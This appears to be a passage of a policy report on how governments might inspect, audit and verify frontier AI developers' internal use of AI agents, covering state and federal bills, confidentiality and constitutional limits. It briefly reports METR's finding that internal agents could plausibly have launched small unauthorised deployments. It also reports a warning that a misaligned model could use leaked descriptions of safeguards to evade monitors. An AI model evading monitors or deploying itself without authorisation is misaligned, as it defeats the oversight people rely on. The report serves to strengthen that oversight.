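Inspectors also need a standard to inspect against. A reactor's licence specifies which equipment must work and within what limits, and bank examiners can compare a bank's capital with a legal minimum. There is no similar agreement on how closely a company must monitor an AI agent. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI complained that no law or proposal required developers' safety practices to be adequate to the risks. Without such a standard, an inspector could establish that a company had broken its own rules, but not that the rules were too weak.

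Reactors also change slowly, and their owners often need the NRC's approval for important changes. A developer may alter an internal agent every day, so what a resident inspector learned about the agent in March might be badly out of date by June. Banking is a closer comparison in this respect, because traders can change a bank's risks within hours and the evidence is mostly electronic.

The small number of frontier developers makes inspection easier. Two inspectors at each of the United States' roughly 54 nuclear plants would total about 108 people. Dividing the same number among ten frontier developers would give each company a team of nearly 11. Cost is therefore not an obvious reason to reject resident inspectors for AI, though recruiting 108 qualified people would be much harder than funding their salaries.

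### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the requirement into law as SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Large developers will need an audit every year from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires one. A bill before the New York State Senate and Assembly would provide for verifiers whom developers engage to check that the developers follow their own frameworks.

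Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer hires the auditor and may pay it. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with expertise in frontier model safety.

The audit covers internal use because the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the section of the law that requires a safety framework, and that framework must cover catastrophic risk from internal use. The same section requires quarterly summaries of internal risk assessments, so the auditor should also notice if the company did not send them. But the auditor does not judge whether the framework is adequate. If a company's framework promised only to check its agents' permissions once a year, one check a year would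 satisfy the auditor.

The law grants the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, but it does not mention staff or live systems. Logs are presumably materials, but an interview with an engineer arguably is not. The law also gives the auditor no right to visit the company's premises. It mentions them only as a security measure, under which a company may require the auditor to read documents on site and may forbid taking notes or copies.

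Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the company can redact that version too.

### Auditors and verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create two layers of private inspection. The lower layer would be an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois, but the auditor would have access to "personnel" and "systems" as well as documents.

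The upper layer is a licensed verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation. This verifier would judge whether a developer's framework, monitoring and safeguards were adequate, and the bill expressly covers internal use. The verifier would assess the company continuously and report at least every six months. If a favourable finding stopped being valid, for instance because a model had gained a new ability, the verifier would have to say so within seven days.

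| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act audit | FRONTIER Act verifier | METR's 2026 exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor | Developer | Developer | Developer, from licensed firms | METR and the companies, by agreement |
| Who pays | Developer | Developer | Presumably the developer | METR accepts no payment |
| What the assessor judges | Compliance | Compliance with the company's framework | Adequacy of safeguards | Risk from internal agents |
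| Access | Necessary materials | Materials, records, staff and systems | Same, unredacted | Internal models and non-public information |
| Who receives the findings | State and public, with redactions | Officials and public, with redactions | Under Secretary and developer at the same time; public, with redactions | Each company privately; public, with redactions |
| Internal use | Covered through the framework | Covered through the framework | Expressly covered | The main subject |

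Under the bill, the Under Secretary could check the verifier's work by ordering an additional assessment at any time, including after a safety incident, or by asking for the supporting materials. The verifier would have to describe any important limit the company placed on its access. A company that refused access could owe up to $1 million per day.

A company has 14 days to tell the verifier what it will do about any recommendations, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether that is enough. The Under Secretary receives the verifier's opinion within 30 days of the original report. But the bill penalises companies for failing to respond or refusing access, and does not clearly penalise a company that responds on time and rejects the advice, so it only partly addresses ARI's complaint about adequacy. Officials could use an emergency order to force a change to internal use, but only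 if the catastrophic risk was imminent.

The timetable is also slow. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the Under Secretary would have until 28 August to write the licensing rules. If the first verifier with capacity to take on work were then licensed on 1 January 2028, the largest developers would have until 1 January 2029 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until summer 2029. Given how quickly Claude took over research tasks at Anthropic in 2026, the first verifier could enter a company very different from today's.

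The thresholds also exclude a laboratory that has no customers and therefore no revenue, no matter how much it spends. The audit requirement applies only to a developer that has earned more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. For the verifier requirement, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

Anthropic's draft bill would probably close this gap. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind the draft covers developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each developer and its models. The department could ask a federal judge to halt a model's release or use, but only over specified near-term catastrophic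 risks.

### The case for private verifiers

The FRONTIER Act's verifiers resemble the private certifiers in an earlier proposal by the policy analyst Dean Ball. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify developers that choose to take part. In return, the developers would receive protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. Fathom, a nonprofit that has advocated independent verification, welcomed the federal bill.

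Private bodies could probably hire specialists and update their tests faster than a government department. But Ball's incentive, protection against customers' lawsuits, is poorly suited to internal deployment. A company that keeps its best model to itself has no customers who could misuse it, so it gains nothing from that protection. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by making verification compulsory for the largest developers.

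The federal bill gives legal protection to the verifiers instead. People harmed by a catastrophic risk from a model could sue its licensed verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. There is a case for this, because few firms would enter such a small market if one mistake could bankrupt them. However, fear of being sued is one reason accountants check their clients' figures carefully. The bill relies mainly on the threat of losing a licence, which the Under Secretary could revoke if models the verifier had approved turned out not to be adequately safe.

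### Government examiners, pledges and the White House Accord

The August blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is the closest of these proposals to bank supervision. The federal government would set binding standards, and government examiners would check that each developer met them. The plan would also give the government information about models that developers use only internally. It would lapse after nine years unless Congress renewed it. In *Americans for Responsible Innovation Releases Framework for Federal AI Governance* (Rocco), ARI's president, Brad Carson, compares AI developers with carmakers, banks and drug companies, which already follow federal rules.

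In September 2026, Dario Amodei voluntarily committed Anthropic to accepting embedded outside evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. If the companies carry this out well, the evaluators could learn more about everyday internal use than an annual auditor in Illinois would. They might also start work sooner than any federal inspector.

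A company can withdraw a commitment it made voluntarily. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group ARI argues that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. An embedded evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement might also find something alarming and have no right to tell the government. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would address this by requiring assessors to report the most serious risks within 72 hours.

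The White House Accord, also voluntary, commits its six signatories to hiring an external auditor. It does not legally require them to show the auditor particular logs or to send the government the findings, so its value depends mostly on the contracts the companies write.

### Does the state get a right of entry?

None of the audit or verification schemes gives government officials a right to enter a developer's premises. In Illinois and under the FRONTIER Act, private assessors would enter the premises and officials would read their reports. Anthropic's draft also relies on outside evaluators. The companies' pledges and the White House Accord could not create a right of entry. ARI's examiners would be officials and would presumably need some access to the company to do their job, but a statute would need to define that access.

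The EU AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model through technical access, which can include access to its source code. Such access could be more useful than visiting a building, but it is not the same as a right to question engineers and see how they use a model. The clearest American inspection right is in Title VII of the Defense Production Act, which allows the president to inspect "premises or property" as well as records. The dispute about that law's scope would apply to inspections too, so a single visit to check a company's security would be easier to defend than a permanent office for safety inspectors.

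A right of entry would be useful even if officials rarely used it. If a verifier reported that a company was keeping its staff away from interviews, officials could visit and interview the staff themselves. Without that right, they would have to rely on fines and on another verifier, whom the company would usually choose.

### METR's trial of outside assessment

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, is the best available evidence on whether outsiders can assess internal use at several companies. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and their raw written reasoning, and told it how they monitored the models and how fast their research was progressing.

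METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each company which non-public facts it could publish, and then published an assessment of the industry. It concluded that internal AI agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised deployments but could not have made them very robust.

The exercise shows that rival companies can share sensitive information with the same outside assessor within a few weeks. METR designed it to be repeated regularly. The companies had no right to approve the industry report, which gave METR more editorial independence than in earlier work. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made small changes in response to comments.

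Any company could leave METR's exercise without the public being told, up until it approved the use of its non-public information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. The companies could also redact or anonymise facts about themselves. METR disclosed these changes only if it thought the missing facts were highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting details were removed without an explicit note.

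METR says that its need for good relations with the companies affected the design of the exercise and some of its decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and these choices were probably reasonable for a trial that depended on the companies' consent. A regulator, however, would want to know early on which company has the weakest controls.

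The report appeared 64 days after the assessment period ended. The delay would matter less if a regulator had received the private findings in March, but neither METR nor the companies were required to share them with one.

### Can an assessor stay independent?

METR's experience suggests that payment is only one threat to an evaluator's independence. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access and free use of their models. It still depends on these companies because they can refuse to take part in its next assessment. A legal right of access would largely remove this pressure, since a company could not end the visits in response to a blunt report.

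The main worry about paid verifiers is that their clients can leave. If a verifier had four clients that paid equal fees, losing one would cost it a quarter of its income. With only five to ten frontier developers in the country, it might never find a replacement. Everyone involved would know that a damaging report might lose the verifier a client, so a developer could influence it without offering a bribe or even complaining.

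Financial auditing has the same problem, which Congress partly remedied after the Enron scandal. It barred accounting firms from selling many other services to companies they audit, required them to rotate the partners in charge, and created a board to inspect the auditors. The FRONTIER Act would require rules on conflicts of interest and an annual report by the Government Accountability Office on the verifiers' independence. It would also require the verifier to send its assessment to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not see the official version first.

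A more direct solution would be for the regulator to assign a licensed verifier and charge the company a fee. Banks and nuclear plants have a similar arrangement, in which the industry pays for inspections but doesn't choose the inspectors. A developer might object to admitting a firm it doesn't trust, so the law could let it challenge a verifier for a specific conflict of interest.

Government inspectors can also come to share the outlook of the companies they supervise, or start thinking about a job there, a problem usually called regulatory capture. In 2009, the Columbia professor David Beim examined the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision before the financial crisis and found that its staff were too deferential to banks. One employee told him about seeing this deference set in within three weeks. The usual remedies are to rotate inspectors, make them work in teams, and delay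 their moves into the industry. Senior bank examiners, for example, must generally wait a year before working for a bank they supervised.

### Finding enough qualified people

These remedies all make it harder to staff the inspections. Someone who can read an AI company's training code and judge its monitoring has probably worked for a developer, wants to, or could earn much more by doing so. If the law excludes everyone with recent ties to the industry, it excludes many of the best candidates. Rotation adds to the difficulty because an inspector may need months to learn how a company's systems work.

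The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to show technical qualifications and independence from the AI industry. They could subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, who would have to meet the same conflict-of-interest rules. A university security group, for example, could then contribute to one test without becoming a full verification firm. But subcontracting would not help much if developers had already hired most of the people who understand their internal systems.

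The NRC's division of labour would make better use of a small number of experts. A resident at an AI company would mainly need to know which agents were running, where the logs were, what had changed since last month and whom to ask about it, which would not require a leading researcher. Specialists could visit several companies to test monitors or examine unusual behaviour. Two residents at each of ten developers and 30 shared specialists would come to 50 people, compared with the 108 needed for full teams.

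Fifty specialists would still outnumber the AI Office's 40 safety staff and would be difficult to recruit. A regulator could begin by placing residents at the few developers with the most capable internal models and asking evaluators already embedded there to share their findings. It would need to learn enough from them to ask its own questions, because the examiners at JPMorgan Chase had plenty of staff and legal power but did not ask for the missing information.

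## Trade secrets, security and constitutional limits

An examiner who asks an AI developer good questions learns information that would be very valuable to competitors and foreign intelligence services. Developers therefore object that even an honest and competent regulator could put their secrets at risk. In the United States, the Constitution also limits officials' power to enter a company's premises, disclose its secrets and require it to write reports.

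### What a regulator's files would contain

If a developer reported that an unreleased agent now designs most of its training data, a rival who saw the report would learn which research method was working. Test results would show the rival which abilities to expect in the next product. A list of the agent's permissions and monitors would help a thief decide where to start.

Charnock and colleagues add that figures on computing power could reveal a new training run well before the model's release, which might lead competitors to speed up their own automated research. They also warn that a misaligned model could use a description of a company's safeguards to evade them. This could happen because developers train models on text from the internet, where a leaked report might end up.

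The objection is strongest when it concerns the regulator's whole collection, because a single breach could expose several companies' accounts of their own weaknesses rather than one developer's secrets. The Commerce Department expected up to 15 companies to report under its 2024 proposal. They would have had to report who possessed each model's weights, how the weights were protected, and where their large computing clusters were, all of which would help a thief plan to steal the models.

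The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security called this information "extremely sensitive" in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), and asked for advice on storing it. SIIA (2024), a software trade association, objected to using email because an intruder in the inbox would have both a file and its password, even if the bureau sent the password in a separate message. SIIA wanted isolated storage, strict access controls and a limit on how much the bureau collected.

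CCIA (2024), which represents computer and internet companies, wanted the rule to specify its security protocols. CCIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) both asked the bureau to exempt the reports from Freedom of Information Act requests. None of the three groups asked the bureau to abandon the rule on these grounds.

Industry made a similar argument against SB 53. In a joint letter quoted in the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the summaries of internal risk. Without very strong safeguards, they wrote, the law could "unintentionally make us less safe". They cited a warning from the governor's expert group that specific vulnerabilities need careful disclosure. But the group was recommending that people who can fix a flaw hear about it first, which is little reason to oppose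 a confidential report to the state.

Anthropic supported the bill, including the confidential summaries, so at least one company with valuable secrets thought the risk acceptable. It probably risked less than most of its competitors, because it already publishes more than they do about its internal models.

### How well have governments kept such secrets?

Kwon and Casper write that other high-stakes sectors have solved this problem, and cite banking, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals as precedents. The record is more mixed than that:

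- **Banking.** In 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency disclosed that intruders had been reading about 100 of its email accounts since 2023. They had access to some 150,000 messages, including sensitive information about banks' finances. JPMorgan Chase and BNY reportedly cut back on sending the agency information electronically.
- **Chemicals.** In January 2024, intruders got into a system where chemical plants had filed security plans and assessments of their own vulnerabilities. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran it, found no evidence that they had copied anything, but warned the plants that they might have seen the files.
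- **Securities.** In 2016, hackers took unpublished company results from the Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system. Traders used them to make more than $4 million.
- **Medicines.** In late 2020, hackers took documents about Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine from the European Medicines Agency. Some later appeared online, apparently after someone had altered them.

Legal duties of confidentiality covered all this information. They can restrain officials and defeat a competitor's records request, but they do not stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing it. SIIA suggested one of CISA's filing portals as a possible model for the AI reports nine months after intruders had broken into CISA's chemical security system.

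These cases show that breaches happen, but not how often, because nobody counts the regulators that kept their files safe. The risk also grows with the number of regulators holding a report. Suppose a developer sends the same report to California, New York and the EU, and each regulator has a 5% chance of a serious breach in any year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one breach is about 14% in a year (1 − 0.95^3) and 54% over five years (1 − 0.95^15). The regulators could reduce this risk by having one of them keep the only copy and let the others read it there.

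A developer's own systems can leak too, as the break-in at OpenAI and the accidental exposure of xAI's models showed, so disclosure to a regulator should be judged by how much risk the regulator's copy adds. A copy of a two-page summary may add very little. But if a poorly protected government office holds a file that explains how to bypass a company's monitors, it could easily become the best place to steal that file.

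### Matching the protection to the secret

Officials do not need to hold everything they are entitled to see. The table sorts information roughly from least to most sensitive.

| Information | What a leak could do | Suitable protection |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of an unreleased model | Alert rivals and thieves to it | Confidential filing, with publication after release or a fixed delay |
| Evaluation results | Reveal unreleased abilities, such as skill at hacking | Confidential filing, exempt from public records law |
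| Agents' uses and permissions | Reveal research methods and routes into the company's systems | Broad description in the filing; details viewed at the company |
| Safeguards against insiders | Show a malicious employee what nobody checks | Confidential annex, named readers, no onward sharing without notice to the company |
| Code | Give a rival the results of years of research | Viewing on the developer's premises, without copies |
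| Weights | Give a thief the model itself | Tests on the developer's own systems; the regulator holds no copy |

Criminal penalties for officials who leak would make most sense for the last three rows, where a single disclosure could do lasting damage.

Even within one row, some details are much more sensitive than others. Charnock and colleagues distinguish the methods a company uses to train a model to behave well from the safeguards that catch it when it misbehaves. The training methods rarely reveal a specific weakness, but the design of a monitor might. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish general accounts of both and send the details to regulators or trusted evaluators through secure channels. Delaney and colleagues recommend a confidential annex for the same reason.

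A regulator that views records on the developer's premises without keeping a copy cannot easily return to the evidence later, and the company could alter a log between visits. One remedy is for the company to keep the records while the regulator keeps a cryptographic hash of each file. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and almost any change to the file produces a different string. An official could then check that a log shown in June was the same as the one shown in March, without the regulator storing sensitive records that could be stolen. The hash would not prove that the original log was accurate.

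The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, by contrast, would let the Department of Energy demand model weights. The department guards nuclear weapons secrets, so it is better placed than most agencies to protect the weights. But it would be collecting several companies' most valuable models, even though it could often test them on the companies' own systems.

### What the existing laws promise

| Protection | SB 53 | RAISE | EU AI Act |
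|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential filing | Required for summaries of internal-use risk | Required for the same summaries | Article 78 imposes a general duty of confidentiality |
| Public records | Express exemption for the summaries, incident reports and employees' reports | New York's records law lets agencies withhold trade secrets | The Commission can refuse access to protect commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure |
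| Access and storage | Only staff with a specific need to know | Secure filing system | Officials may request only strictly necessary data, and must secure it and delete it when they no longer need it |
| Onward sharing | Express power covers incident and employees' reports, but not the summaries | The office may share incident reports with other government bodies | Authorities may exchange information under confidentiality duties |
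| Penalties | The act's fines are for developers | The act's fines are for developers | Officials have a duty of professional secrecy and can face discipline |

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have made companies publish their assessments of internal models. Late in the process, in September 2025, legislators amended the bill to require confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services instead. The Legislature explained in the enacted text that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

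SB 53 is less clear about which reports the state may pass on. Kwon and Casper read it as covering reports in general, but it expressly allows the state to share only incident reports and employees' reports. A developer could therefore argue that the state must keep the internal-use summaries to itself. When officials share reports, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security, but the decision is still theirs.

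Both state laws let companies redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, New York requires a company to explain its redactions where possible and keep the full version for five years, and California has the same rule. The industry groups complained that companies should not have to justify any redactions. Without this requirement, however, a company could use the exemptions to hide embarrassing test results as well as real secrets.

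Neither state statute creates a penalty for an official who leaks. Federal law is stricter. The Defense Production Act, which the 2024 proposal relied on, makes wilful disclosure of confidential survey answers a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. The federal Trade Secrets Act carries the same maximum sentence, and a convicted official also loses their job. These penalties may deter careless or disloyal officials, but secure computers also require funding. Legislative staff estimated that California's emergency office might need a few million dollars a year for its duties under SB 53, possibly with a large initial cost for computer systems.

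Confidentiality also makes it harder for the public to judge the regulator. SB 53 does not require California to publish even a count of the internal-use summaries it receives. The state could report how many companies filed on time, or how often it asked for more information, without exposing companies' secrets. The White House could likewise publish the procedural rules of its testing framework.

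### Inspections and the Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches protects businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a plumbing and electrical firm in Idaho refused to admit a workplace safety inspector who had no warrant. The Supreme Court sided with the firm but made warrants for such inspections fairly easy to get. An inspector who does not suspect a violation can still get a warrant by showing that the agency chose the business under a neutral plan, and a judge can issue it without telling the business beforehand.

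An AI regulator could probably meet this standard if Congress gave it a right of entry. A plan to visit every frontier developer twice a year, on dates chosen at random, would not single anyone out.

Officials can sometimes inspect a "closely regulated" industry without a warrant. *New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about a vehicle junkyard, set out three conditions:

1. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
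2. Inspections without a warrant must be necessary for the regulation to work.
3. The statute must give the owner fair notice and limit the inspectors' discretion over when, where and what they search.

In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court kept this exception narrow. It said it had recognised only four industries as closely regulated: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and vehicle junkyards. It held that hotels did not qualify, though cities had long regulated them.

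Frontier AI developers would probably not qualify today as a closely regulated industry, which the government can sometimes inspect without a warrant. They need no licence, and the few laws that cover them mostly require documents. The newness of their best-known products would not necessarily disqualify them. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mines, the Court remarked that if only long-regulated industries qualified, a new industry as dangerous as nuclear power never could. Supporters of inspection could make the same argument about AI, though Congress would first need to pass detailed safety rules.

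Warrantless inspections would still have trouble with *Burger*'s second condition, that they be necessary to further the regulatory scheme. Surprise matters because an engineer can change an agent's permissions in seconds, but a judge can approve an unannounced visit. The country also has so few frontier developers that getting a warrant for each visit would take little work. A permanent office for resident inspectors is a harder case, because an ordinary inspection warrant does not authorise officials to stay indefinitely. Congress would probably have to make their presence a condition of a licence, as it is at nuclear plants.

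*Patel* also matters for demands that involve no visit. Los Angeles could punish hotel owners on the spot for refusing to show their guest registers. The Court held that an owner must first have a chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill seems vulnerable on this point because it imposes daily fines and has no procedure for objecting. Congress could fix this by letting a company challenge a demand before a judge and starting the fines only if the company lost.

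Requirements to file routine reports have stronger legal support. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that made banks report large cash transactions. No court has decided how any of these cases applies to AI developers.

### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this can apply to trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data in order to sell pesticides. The main issue was whether the company could reasonably have expected the agency to keep the data secret, and the answer depended on the year:

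| When Monsanto submitted the data | What federal law said | Would disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No promise of confidentiality | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | A promise to protect trade secrets | Yes, if it defeated the company's reasonable expectations |
| After September 1978 | The agency could use or disclose much of the data | No, because Monsanto knew the terms and submitted the data anyway |

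A confidential report on internal use would probably not be a taking by itself, since a secret keeps its value as long as the regulator keeps it. But if California published one of the summaries, the developer could argue that SB 53 had guaranteed confidentiality, as federal law did for Monsanto from 1972 to 1978. A successful claim would compensate the developer only after the damage was done. The claim would be weaker if hackers stole the summary, because the state would not have chosen to disclose it.

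A legislature could try to avoid takings claims by warning companies in advance that it might publish their reports. This worked for pesticide data submitted after 1978, partly because Monsanto got permission to sell its products in return. A developer that uses a model only internally isn't selling it, so it needs no permission and gets nothing in exchange for the secret. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* therefore supports forced publication less strongly for internal models than for released ones.

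Lower courts have also been wary of forced publication. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand, although the judges in the majority disagreed about the reasoning.

The closest AI case concerns another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets and compels it to speak. In March 2026, a federal district judge declined to block the law while the case continued. The case is about public disclosure, so a final ruling may not settle what a state can require developers to disclose to it confidentially.

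### Confidential reports and compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people or companies speak. Courts apply strict scrutiny to many laws that compel speech, requiring the government to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), required disclosures of factual, uncontroversial information in commercial advertising need only be reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome. A report on internal AI agents is not advertising, so it is uncertain which test would apply.

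A confidential reporting requirement is easier to defend against a constitutional challenge than a public one. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), an investment manager objected to reporting its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected the objection, partly because only the commission would see the report. The government wanted the information in order to regulate, and was not making the firm deliver a message to the public.

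Confidentiality does not guarantee that a reporting law will survive a First Amendment challenge. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a California children's privacy law that required online businesses to assess whether their services could expose children to harmful material, plan how to reduce the risk, and give the report to the attorney general on request. The law made these reports confidential, but the court applied strict scrutiny and found that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made businesses give opinions on a contested subject and act as censors for the state.

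SB 53 differs from that law in at least two ways. First, a question about whether an agent can edit its own monitoring software has little to do with what anyone may read or publish. Second, the quarterly duty covers only a summary of "any assessment" the company has made, so it doesn't clearly force a company to form an opinion it would not otherwise have. That wording weakens oversight but may make the law easier to defend in court.

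SB 53's publication requirements face more First Amendment risk. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit ruled against a law that required social media companies to submit reports, which the state would publish, on how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that publishing a safety framework likewise forces it to take a position on catastrophic risk. California would answer that a framework describes the company's procedures for a dangerous technology, not its views on matters of public debate.

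Legal scholars have written more about whether the First Amendment protects what AI models produce. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued that it often does, largely because of the rights of the people who create and use the models. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), Peter Salib argued that it does not, because no person is communicating through the output. He concluded that courts should therefore review safety regulation less strictly.

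On either view, it is hard to argue that an agent repairing training code overnight is speaking to anyone. But the company's report about that agent is the company's own speech, which neither argument directly addresses. No court has decided whether a state can require a confidential report on internal AI use.

Until a court rules on this, how vulnerable a reporting requirement is to challenge may depend on how its questions are worded. A developer asked how many people can reach the weights has to report a fact, much as a bank or a chemical plant might have to about its own security. Asking it to explain why its internal use is acceptably safe calls for an opinion, which looks more like the requirement in *NetChoice*. A full safety case, such as the one Delaney and colleagues recommend, would therefore be easier to challenge than a list of figures. A legislature that wanted both could put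 them in separate sections, so that the regulator would still receive the figures if a court struck down the safety case requirement.

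## Cost, delay and competitiveness

Writing a report takes staff time, even if the report is confidential and raises no constitutional problem. Industry groups often object to the "burden" of reporting duties, which can mean the cost of complying, the delay to research, or the possibility that a company might fall behind rivals, especially in China. These objections need separate answers, because a duty can be expensive without delaying research, and a delay helps only rivals that don't face the same delay.

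### What a report costs

The most useful official estimate comes from the reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024. In its Federal Register notice, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security expected reporting to take 5,000 hours a year across all companies, and thought that "between zero and 15" companies exceeded its thresholds. If they shared the work equally, 15 companies would each spend 333 hours a year, or about two months of one employee's time, while five would each spend 1,000 hours.

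There seems to be no comparable official estimate for SB 53, RAISE or the EU's Code of Practice. The table therefore applies the bureau's 5,000 hours to a company with revenue of $500 million, the threshold for most of the state duties. The other assumptions are illustrative.

| Yearly expense | Assumptions | Cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal survey, 15 companies | 333 hours at $200 an hour | $67,000 | 0.01% |
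| Federal survey, 5 companies | 1,000 hours at $200 an hour | $200,000 | 0.04% |
| The same, if the bureau's estimate was ten times too low | 10,000 hours at $200 an hour | $2 million | 0.4% |
| Share of a state AI office's costs | 20 officials at $250,000 each, split among 10 companies | $500,000 | 0.1% |
| Team to run tests and write a full safety case | 20 people at $500,000 each | $10 million | 2% |

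For a company of this size, the paperwork is a weak objection. A safety team is a more serious expense, but a company that follows its own safety policy already pays for much of one. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes much of SB 53 as codifying what major companies already claim to do. R Street's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns instead of heavy compliance burdens. Both could be right about a company that does less than it claims, since the law would make it pay for safety work it claims to do but doesn't.

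The objection is stronger for a small laboratory. For the hypothetical company that spent $150 million on a training run, a $10 million safety team would add about 7% to that expense. A threshold based on research spending would cover laboratories without customers, and a law that used one should probably impose fewer requirements on the smaller laboratories. Omaar (2024) worried in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* that the federal computing threshold could burden open-source projects. The bureau had already noted that all or virtually all models then in use fell below its threshold. But computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold will cover smaller projects over time unless officials raise it.

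Counting hours also understates the disruption. The bureau would have given companies 30 days to answer its questions, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify one. The people who know the answers are often the engineers running the model, and they would have had to drop other work at short notice several times a year.

Some companies may worry less about writing a report than about the regulation that could follow. In *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024), a note to clients, the law firm Mayer Brown expected the reports to inform further regulation. A company could easily spare 333 hours for paperwork and still oppose the rule because its answers might lead to a licence requirement. That fear is reasonable, but it is mainly an argument against the licence requirement. Legislators could address it by barring officials from using the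 reports to impose a licence requirement without a new statute.

### How long research has to wait

A company can write a report while its agents keep working, but during a standstill it has to continue its research with the old agent instead of the new one. The loss from a standstill depends on how much the new agent would have sped up the research.

Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on research, or about $2.7 million a day, and has to wait 30 days before it can use a new agent.

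| Speed of research with the new agent, compared with the old | Research lost, in days of work at the old speed | Days behind schedule when the wait ends | Cost of the lost work at the old speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 3 | 2.7 | $8 million |
| 2 times | 30 | 15 | $82 million |
| 10 times | 270 | 27 | $740 million |

In the middle row, the company does 30 days of work during the standstill. With the new agent, it would have done the same work in 15 days, so it ends up 15 days behind. One standstill can't put it more than 30 days behind, but the faster the agent, the more research it could have done in those days. Even the smallest loss in the table is about 40 times the survey's $200,000 cost.

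The delays also add up if the company uses each model to build the next. If it built four new models a year, it would fall about 11 days further behind each year in the first row and 60 days in the second.

The first row is probably closer to present conditions. OpenAI reported that its researchers were each running more experiments in August 2026 than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, though its computing power had also grown. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its progress. The Institute for Progress (IFP) says that, as of August, benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up in model capabilities.

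If AI research does accelerate, a standstill will limit its pace. In the most worrying case that IFP considers, jumps in ability as large as the one that came with Mythos would happen every week or even every day. A company that had to wait 30 days before each model could help build its successor would then get through only about 12 generations a year, however fast its agents worked.

Some people want such a limit to be available. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development. They are worried about the same conditions that make a standstill expensive, so a high cost does not show that the delay is a mistake. However, a standstill for every new model would slow research even when nobody had decided that the model was dangerous. For such a large decision, it seems better to set thresholds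 for severe risk first, as IFP suggests.

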